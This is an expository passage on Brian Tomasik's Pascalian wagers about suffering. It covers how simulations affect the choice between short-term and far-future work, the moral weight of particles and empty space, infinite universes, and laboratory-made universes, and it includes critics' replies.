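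He defines a copy of you as any physical system that runs the same decision-making process and so makes the same choice. A copy must share your current perceptions and behavior, but its wider surroundings can differ. If you decide to help animals today, all your copies decide to help the animals around them.

Most simulations are probably short, because a civilization can run many short ones with the computing power needed for one long one. Helping animals in the short term does good on the real Earth and in every simulation that contains those animals. Work on the far future does good only in worlds that have one, so the same effort by your copies in short simulations doesn't matter because their worlds end too soon.

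Tomasik compares the two kinds of work with the formula *L*/*S* = *TD*/(*E*/*N* + *F*). His unit of sentience is one year of a typical human's experience.

| Letter | Meaning | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Expected good if all your copies work on the far future | |
| *S* | Expected good if all your copies work on the short term | |
| *E* | Sentience on Earth over the next century or two | |
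| *N* | Average sentience in all the computations a civilization will later run | *N*/*E* = 10^30 |
| *T* | How many times more it matters to influence a unit of far-future sentience, which may be more intense and easier to control | 10^4 |
| *D* | A discount for the difficulty of helping anyone in the far future | 10^−3 |
| *F* | The fraction of *N* in detailed simulations of planets at about our stage of history | 10^−6 |

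The formula takes three steps to derive, if we assume that civilizations simulate humans in proportion to how common humans are among civilizations.

1. For each real Earth, simulated Earths contain *FN* units of sentience in total. Since one Earth contains *E* units, there are *FN*/*E* simulated Earths for each real one.
2. Far-future work is worth *N* × *T* × *D* on the real Earth and nothing in the simulations, so *L* = *NTD*. Short-term work is worth *E* on each of the 1 + *FN*/*E* Earths, so *S* = *E* + *FN*.
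3. Dividing *L* by *S* gives *NTD*/(*E* + *FN*), which is the same as *TD*/(*E*/*N* + *F*).

If there are no simulations, *F* is zero and the ratio is 10^4 × 10^−3 × 10^30 = 10^31. With *F* = 10^−6, the ratio falls by a factor of 10^24, to about 10/10^−6 = 10^7, so far-future work is still ten million times as good as short-term help. A larger future would no longer increase the ratio much, because *E*/*N* is already negligible beside *F*. A civilization with more computing power has more minds to influence, but also runs more simulations in which people repeat their short-term help.

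### Where the numbers come from

Tomasik admits that his inputs are rough. He gets *T* = 10^4 by supposing that 0.01% of the far future's sentience will be in simulations with emotions 10^8 times as intense as those on Earth.

For *D*, he imagines being 75% confident that an action will reduce wild-animal populations in the short run. Subtracting the 25% chance that it will increase them leaves 50%. On many far-future questions, his confidence is closer to 53% against 47%, which leaves 6%, roughly a tenth as much. He then multiplies by another 0.01 because later generations may have different values, and an AI may not keep the goals that people try to give it. The estimate depends heavily on the guess of 53%. At 50%, as in Hiller and Hasan's symmetrical cases, *D* would be zero and the far-future work would have no expected value.

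For *F*, he suggests a 0.05% chance that advanced civilizations will devote 20% of their sentience to ancestor simulations, an expected share of 10^−4. He assumes that 1% of those simulations cover a period like ours. He says the true share could be close to 100% or below 10^−15.

Tomasik notes that other inputs could make short-term work better. Changing *F* alone is not enough, because his *T* and *D* multiply to 10 and *F* cannot be greater than 1, so the ratio cannot fall below about 10. Short-term work is better only if *TD* is smaller than *E*/*N* + *F*. For example, if civilizations ran simulations mainly for research, emotions in them would be about as intense as ours, so *T* might be close to 1, and simulations of periods like the present might make up 1% of all sentience. With *D* unchanged, the ratio is 10^−3/10^−2 = 0.1, which makes short-term work ten times as good.

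In this example, both *T* and *F* differ from Tomasik's estimates by a factor of 10,000. The low value of *T* is harder to defend than the value of *F*, because *T* is an average, and in his estimate 0.01% of future sentience is enough to raise it to 10^4.

*F* could also be much lower than Tomasik assumes, because a civilization with enough computing power might need only a tiny fraction of it to run every simulation it wanted. He guesses that *F* would still be no lower than 10^−15 or 10^−20, because a few civilizations might value ancestor simulations for their own sake. With his *T* and *D*, those values give ratios of 10^16 and 10^21. He also allows that far-future fanaticism could return if people could permanently change the amount of suffering in fundamental physics.

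### Do copies count?

Some people doubt that many identical experiences matter more than one. On this view, if 1,000 copies of you help 1,000 copies of the same person, you have helped only once. Far-future work may lose less of its value on this view, because future minds could be more varied. Tomasik replies with Bostrom's argument that if the universe is infinite, every possible experience already occurs somewhere, so on this view nobody could cause or prevent suffering.

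Others doubt that simulated people can suffer. Tomasik points out that anyone with this doubt should also worry less about the far future, since most minds then would probably be digital.

He is more troubled by the possibility that reducing suffering will free up computing power. If a simulated Earth with fewer wild animals takes less computation to run, the simulators might run more Earths. A 10% cut in wildlife that led to 10% more simulations would prevent very little suffering. He notes that more humane slaughter largely avoids this problem, since it spares animals pain without much reducing the computation needed to simulate the world.

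### One copy or all of them

The main weakness of the argument appears when *F* is uncertain. If *F* is known, it makes no difference whether you think of yourself as one copy or as all of them. A single copy picked at random has a probability of 1/(1 + *FN*/*E*) of being on the real Earth. Multiplying this by *NTD* and dividing by *E* gives the same ratio as before.

But suppose there is a 1% chance that *F* is 10^−6 and a 99% chance that there are no simulations. If you decide for all your copies, the expected value of short-term work falls to about 1% of what it was, while the value of far-future work stays the same. The ratio rises from 10^7 to 10^7/0.01 = 10^9, which is still far below 10^31. Tomasik says even a 0.01% chance would be enough for his argument, which would make the ratio 10^11. Harris says in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the probability that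 we live in a simulation at around 20%, so 1% is cautious.

If you count yourself as only one copy, you have at least a 99% chance of being on the real Earth. Your short-term work can then help only one Earth, and the ratio returns to about 10^31. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's comparison that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because your actions will matter a lot if you are right.

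Tomasik concedes in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that this defense of fanaticism might work for someone who counts only one copy. It would also undo his main calculation, because *F* = 10^−6 is an average that comes from a 0.05% chance of many simulations. Someone who accepted those odds would have at least a 99.95% chance of being on the real Earth, so for them the ratio would not fall much below 10^31.

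He thinks counting only one copy is a mistake, because a single decision-making process determines what all of them do. This idea draws on anthropic decision theory, Stuart Armstrong's account of how to choose when you might be any of several identical agents. But someone who counts only the effects that their own body causes will not accept this reasoning, and Tomasik says little in the essay to persuade them.

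You can count only one copy and still reach his answer if you accept, as some philosophers do, that you are more likely to be in a world that contains more observers like you. In the 1% case, there are 10^24 simulated Earths for each real one, so these philosophers would conclude that simulations almost certainly exist. The ratio would again be 10^9.

If you decide for all your copies, the stakes are still astronomical. With 10^24 simulated Earths, short-term help is worth 10^24 times as much as it seems, so a critic of Pascalian reasoning might distrust both sides of the comparison. Tomasik does not think his argument is a strong case of Pascal's mugging, because he finds it reasonably likely that advanced civilizations will run many simulations of people on Earth.

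He warns readers not to take the essay as permission to work only on short-term suffering. Until people know more, he favors a mix of short-term work, far-future work and research into questions like this one. He considers the research especially valuable because the answer could change. He admits that a purely risk-neutral maximizer of expected value, following the rule he defended in 2007, might favor mostly far-future work.

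## Wagers on fundamental physics and infinity

Tomasik's calculation about the far future counts minds that people might one day build, while his essay on fundamental physics is about things that already exist everywhere, such as atoms, electrons and empty space. He was skeptical at first that they could matter morally, but in 2014 he came to think they deserve an extremely small weight. Even this weight produces a Pascalian wager because there are so many of them.

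### Why particles might count

Tomasik gives atoms some moral weight, though he does not think they have feelings like an animal's. His main reason is that he can't find a point at which physical processes become too simple to matter. A hot stove triggers a reflex that pulls the hand away, and two protons placed close together repel each other. The reflex is far more complicated, but in both cases a condition triggers a withdrawal. Most people would say that neither matters, because the reflex is unconscious. Tomasik replies that a burn becomes conscious as its effects spread through the brain, and that a proton's movement can also affect nearby matter. He regards suffering as a matter of degree, so he thinks a very simple system can have a trace of it.

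This is a form of panpsychism, the view that mind in some form exists throughout nature. Many panpsychists believe there is a fact about whether an electron is conscious, but Tomasik thinks that calling it slightly conscious expresses a moral attitude toward what it does.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and Earth has about 10^10 people. If each atom has 10^−70 times as much sentience as a person, the atoms together have about as much as all humans (10^80 × 10^−70 = 10^10). If each atom has more than that, the atoms together count for more than all humans.

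It is hard to say which processes would be bad. Two electrons repel each other, which looks like avoidance, but a proton and an electron attract each other. Tomasik suggests that any net force might be a sign of dissatisfaction. He guesses that an ordinary person who accepted his view would be equally likely to find more happiness than suffering in physics or more suffering than happiness.

Magnus Vinding, another suffering-focused writer, offers several objections in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*. Some people have genetic conditions that seem to prevent them from ever feeling pain. Their brains contain as many particles as anyone else's, so particles alone do not seem enough to produce suffering. In animals, suffering depends on specific genes and neural structures. Vinding compares suffering to the desire to attend a Taylor Swift concert to post about it on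 Instagram. Nobody is agnostic about whether electrons have that desire, because we know it requires a complex brain. Suffering is a much broader category, but Vinding thinks the same reasoning should make us doubt that electrons suffer.

The argument from painless people works best against the idea that a person feels whatever their particles feel. On Tomasik's view, an electron could suffer slightly without the person it is part of ever noticing. The argument from neural structures is stronger, but it merely lowers the probability that electrons suffer, and Tomasik's wager requires only a very small probability.

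Vinding also suggests a lexical view, on which no amount of slight discomfort in electrons could be as bad as one case of extreme suffering. Tomasik's own threshold view would likewise give him a reason to reject the wager if particles feel only slight discomfort.

### The long run

Someone could avoid the comparison with humanity by giving each atom a weight far below 10^−70. Tomasik next argues that this only postpones the problem.

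Tomasik generously assumes that intelligent computation could last for 10^200 years, the longest estimate he found for when all protons and neutrons will have decayed. Even then, space would still have vacuum energy, and in the usual picture, short-lived "virtual" particles would keep appearing and vanishing. If ordinary particles have some moral weight, virtual ones presumably do too.

This era might never end. To keep the comparison finite, Tomasik stops the clock when a random quantum fluctuation would be expected to start a new big bang, after about 10^(10^(10^56)) years. The ratio of the empty era to the era of computation is then

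10^(10^(10^56)) / 10^200 = 10^(10^(10^56) − 200).

The number 10^(10^56) has about 10^56 digits, so subtracting 200 from it makes no practical difference. Multiplying the whole ratio by a probability of 10^(−10^(10^55)) makes no practical difference either. Unless the weight given to empty space is zero or almost inconceivably small, nearly all the suffering that will ever exist is in fundamental physics.

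The same era creates a wager for people who care only about minds like ours. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious mind that forms briefly through a random fluctuation. Tomasik cites an estimate that the first would appear after about 10^(10^50) years, which leaves time for a vast number of others before the new big bang. He originally thought this suggested that the physics was wrong, since a typical observer would then be a Boltzmann brain with disordered experiences. He withdrew the objection in 2015 because anthropic decision theory is compatible with huge numbers of such brains.

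The wager can affect people's choices only if they can change this suffering. Tomasik suggests that intelligent beings might be able to change physics permanently. His example is vacuum decay, in which space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads outward at nearly the speed of light. He does not recommend causing it, since it would destroy almost everything people value and the new state might contain more suffering.

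One objection is that a superintelligent Boltzmann brain would eventually make any change that we could. Tomasik answers that our descendants' change would still matter for an astronomical number of years before then. If several permanent changes are possible, whoever acts first may also determine which one happens. But many people would like a livelier universe, so our descendants might create one, and Tomasik worries that this could cause more suffering than anything else intelligent beings ever do. He therefore doesn't know whether people who want to reduce suffering should promote concern for physics.

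Vinding similarly points to what he calls counter-Pascalian wagers. Campaigning for electrons might increase extreme suffering by distracting people from more important problems or by making everyone who works on suffering look absurd. A wager can look compelling merely because nobody has considered the equally speculative possibilities on the other side.

### Whether anything happens in empty space

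The physics behind the long-run argument is uncertain. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that de Sitter space, which is empty space with a positive cosmological constant, eventually settles into a state in which nothing changes. Our universe will come to resemble de Sitter space if dark energy, which accelerates cosmic expansion, stays constant.

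Boddy and colleagues distinguish vacuum fluctuations from Boltzmann fluctuations. A vacuum fluctuation is a spread in the possible results of a measurement, not an event, and it exists even in a state that never changes. A Boltzmann fluctuation is a real change over time, such as a gas briefly becoming more orderly by chance. They argue that Boltzmann fluctuations cannot occur in an unchanging state, and that the vacuum contains no measuring devices to produce other kinds of change. On their account, only a small, finite number of Boltzmann brains could form before space settled down.

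Boddy and colleagues say that static vacuum fluctuations remain, whereas Tomasik took the proposal to mean that virtual particles would disappear altogether, though he said he wasn't sure. The moral question is therefore whether fluctuations that never change can suffer. Tomasik's examples of suffering in physics all involve events, such as one particle moving away from another, so they give him little reason to think so.

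The proposal depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and on there being infinitely many independent quantum states. With only finitely many, a region of space would keep returning close to its earlier states, and Boltzmann brains would form again and again. The same three physicists concede in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) that theories with finitely many states have a Boltzmann brain problem. Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) also discusses an objection by Bennett and Riedel. They point out that a region could be unchanging as a whole while containing changing states, including Boltzmann brains, that are correlated with records outside it.

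The universe might also never reach this state. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. The results suggest that dark energy is weakening, which raises the remote possibility that expansion will reverse and end in a "Big Crunch". The cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks the team has misinterpreted its data. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) presents a model of changing dark energy in which the universe collapses.

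If there is no active empty era, Tomasik thinks physics could still dominate, because ordinary matter far outnumbers minds and would probably remain active long after computation ended. But he considers this case much weaker. The conclusion would again depend on the exact moral weight given to an atom, and a person could reject it by choosing a low enough weight.

Someone who maximizes expected value can't dismiss the original argument so easily. Even if they are 99% sure that the empty era will never come or that nothing will happen in it, the remaining 1% chance subtracts only 2 from an exponent with 10^56 digits. No evidence that cosmologists could realistically collect would make the probability small enough to change the conclusion.

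### Dividing resources

Tomasik does not let this wager decide everything. He uses a moral parliament and suggests the following division of attention, money and other resources:

| Concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Higher animals, especially in nature | 10% |
| Insects and other creatures whose sentience is less certain | 25% |
| Digital minds in the far future | 40% |
| The most speculative cases, including fundamental physics | 25% |

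When a policy would help one group and harm another, Tomasik imagines the delegates bargaining, each giving up what matters less to it. He says this takes unfamiliar kinds of suffering into account without requiring all efforts to go to neutrinos and gluons.

Tomasik refuses to split a medical budget between two drugs, but that case differs from this one because both drugs relieve the same pain, so a director can compare them directly. If the moral weight of an atom is a question of values, Tomasik thinks there is no fixed exchange rate between atoms and people. The result can then depend on whether we use atoms or people as the unit.

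Suppose you give equal credence to two moral views. On one, an atom matters 10^−60 times as much as a person, and on the other, 10^−100 times as much. If a person counts as one unit on both views, an atom is worth about 5 × 10^−61 on average, so 10^80 atoms are worth 5 × 10^19 people, far more than humanity's 10^10. If an atom counts as one unit instead, a person is worth about 5 × 10^99 atoms on average, so humanity is worth 5 × 10^109 and outweighs the atoms by a factor of more than 10^29. Giving each view a share of resources avoids having to choose a unit.

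That defense fails for someone who thinks consciousness in particles is a matter of fact. They have a single scale for suffering and are uncertain only about whether particles are on it. Tomasik says that they should give some probability to a pair of virtual particles being conscious, and that almost any probability is enough. If they maximize expected value, keeping 75% of their resources for other causes makes no more sense than splitting the budget between the drugs. They might still divide their effort for a practical reason, since early research on a neglected question may achieve more than later research. But to reject the wager itself, they would need something like bounded utility or small-probability discounting.

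Tomasik's position is only as secure as his certainty that consciousness is not an objective property. A 1% doubt about that would be factual uncertainty. He could give the objective view 1% of the seats in the parliament, but he would need to explain why this uncertainty belongs there when uncertainty about a drug does not.

He also objects to relying on such wagers in general. People can invent any number of them, each seeming to outweigh everything else, and a new discovery can overturn any of them. He takes the physics wager more seriously than most because it follows from other views he holds about minds and the universe.

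Baumann (2020), in *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, reaches a similar position. He considers wagers that the world is large, that it is bad and that people can do a lot to improve it. These wagers can conflict. Someone betting on a bad future might assume that democracies will decline, while someone betting on an easily influenced future might assume that they will survive, because democracies are more open to moral persuasion. Baumann thinks wagers justify moderate changes in priorities. He warns that acting as if a hypothesis were true is different from believing it, and that frequently thinking about a possibility can make it seem more likely than it is. On whether very simple entities are conscious, he agrees that a moral parliament may work better than expected value, because the question is partly about values.

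### Acting as if the universe is infinite

Tomasik's physics wager uses enormous but finite numbers. In *Should We Believe in Infinity?*, he considers what to do if the numbers have no limit. Cosmological evidence suggests that space is flat and infinite, and many theories predict infinitely many universes. But scientists have only ever collected finite data, which a finite model can always fit. Tomasik finds neither side clearly right. He hopes the universe is finite, since it would then contain only a finite amount of suffering, but he thinks it is reasonably likely to be infinite.

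Suppose you think the universe might be infinite. If it is, it probably contains infinitely many copies of you, and whatever you do happens infinitely many times. Your choices matter infinitely more in that case, so Tomasik says you should act as if the universe is infinite. This doesn't necessarily change what you do. If helping an animal is better than doing nothing in a finite universe, it is also better when infinitely many copies of you do the same.

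Tomasik rejects the argument when the two sides disagree about whether infinity makes sense. He imagines a debate between Max, an ordinary mathematician, and Ursula, an ultrafinitist, who thinks that even the idea of counting without end is mistaken. Max tells Ursula to act as if he is right, because her actions would then matter infinitely more. Ursula replies that "infinity" is gibberish to her, and that she might as well tell Max that if "squibberslop" exists, his actions could have "squibbersloper" impact, which is far more important than infinite impact. Tomasik concludes that for any view of what exists, someone can invent another with supposedly higher stakes, and that they can't be compared on a common scale.

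Vinding disagrees in *Suffering, Infinity, and Universe Anti-Natalism* and argues that even a convinced finitist should give infinite value more than an infinitesimal probability. Ursula's reply works only if she finds the word meaningless. If she understands Max but thinks he is wrong, she has no obvious reason to give his view a probability of exactly zero, so the wager applies to her.

Vinding limits the wager in other ways. He suggests giving expected-value reasoning only a share of the moral parliament, perhaps 40%. He also points out that every action has some chance of making an infinite difference, even choosing how strong to make your coffee. Like Hiller and Hasan, he thinks such possibilities usually cancel out.

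Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, has objected that the probabilities would have to match exactly. Vinding replies that people cannot judge probabilities that precisely. He also thinks we should doubt whether assigning numerical probabilities to such claims makes sense, and that we can ignore any probability smaller than that doubt. This is a way of discounting small probabilities, so it shares the problems of any threshold.

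### Larger infinities

Even people who agree that infinity makes sense face another problem, because some infinities are larger than others and there is no largest one. Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the number of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), ℵ₁ for the next larger infinity and ℵ₂ for the one after that.

Suppose action A will certainly prevent ℵ₀ units of suffering. Action B has a tiny chance of preventing ℵ₁ units, so it seems better. But A may have an even smaller chance of preventing ℵ₂ units, which puts A ahead again, and the ranking can keep reversing forever.

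Tomasik tentatively suggests comparing actions at a single, fixed size of infinity. If action A is more likely than action B to prevent ℵ₀ units of suffering, for example, the possibility of preventing larger amounts would not change the ranking. This makes the comparison possible, but it departs from his usual rule that twice as much suffering is twice as bad, because increases beyond some point no longer count. He does not say which size to choose.

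He adds that we should use whichever kind of infinity best fits our moral intuitions. In the standard arithmetic of infinite sets, ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀, so one more victim makes no difference. In the hyperreal numbers, adding one to an infinite number makes it larger, which fits the intuition that harming another being makes the world worse.

### Whether anything we do matters

Bostrom raised a more basic worry. If the universe already contains infinite suffering, preventing a finite amount seems to leave the total unchanged.

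Tomasik answers that in an infinite universe, you should have infinitely many copies who make the same choices you do. If physics is discrete and temperature has a limit, a region the size of our observable universe can be arranged in only finitely many ways. Arrangements should therefore repeat, and your nearest exact copy may be about 10^(10^28) meters away. If you win a campaign for more humane slaughter, infinitely many copies win the same campaign. Within a sphere growing outward from Earth, the number of your copies grows roughly in proportion to the volume, so the share of all suffering that they prevent stays above zero. Tomasik thinks the argument still works if physics is continuous, because small physical differences rarely change a person's decisions.

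This answer requires you to count what all your copies do, as in his simulation argument. It could also fail if the universe has an infinite future in which no new copies appear. Tomasik replies that your copies would still make up a positive share of everything sentient, unless empty, unchanging space is sentient too. Anyone who gave such space even a tiny weight could not use this reply, because the space's infinite duration would reduce the copies' share to zero.

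Vinding's solution, which doesn't rely on copies, would count only the difference an action makes. He imagines an Earth where infinitely many holocausts have already happened and only a hundred years remain. The people there would still have every reason to prevent another one, even though the total would be infinite either way.

Tomasik would leave most of these puzzles to later generations. He thinks many actions that reduce suffering in a finite universe would also be best in an infinite one, and that guiding artificial general intelligence in a better direction is more practical than studying infinite sets.

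### Laboratory universes

Creating a new universe could directly create infinite suffering. Some physicists think it may be possible to make one from a small amount of matter by causing it to inflate, or expand extremely fast. Andrei Linde, one of the founders of inflationary cosmology, has suggested that a milligram of matter might be enough to start a process that produces infinitely many universes. From outside, a new universe might look like a microscopic black hole that soon vanished.

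In his essay on laboratory universes, Tomasik argues that random variation would make every possible history, including the Holocaust, occur infinitely many times. He calls the probability that humans or their descendants will create such universes small but non-negligible, without giving a figure. He puts the probability of a related hypothesis, the physicist Lee Smolin's idea that black holes produce new universes, at perhaps 0.1%.

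He recommends that nobody create such universes, no matter how much happiness they might also contain. People would have little practical reason to create one, since they could not enter it or draw energy from it. But he fears scientists would do it out of curiosity. Of about 100 people he asked online, 37 favored creating such universes and 62 opposed it.

According to inflationary theory, new universes already form constantly, so it is unclear how much creating them in a laboratory would add. The researcher Carl Shulman argues that only the proportions of happiness and suffering across all universes may matter, and that creating more universes might leave these unchanged. Tomasik has a strong intuition that extra universes make things worse. Yet his answer to Bostrom relies on the share of all suffering that copies prevent. If only shares matter, adding universes with the same mix of experiences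 might make no difference.

Vinding thinks that preventing the creation of universes could be the most important cause. He considers it a more plausible way to affect infinite value than influencing a civilization that lasts forever, because a civilization that risks extinction every year is practically certain to die out eventually. That reasoning holds if the annual risk stays above some fixed level, but not if it falls fast enough. A risk that started at 1% and halved every year would never add up to more than 2%.
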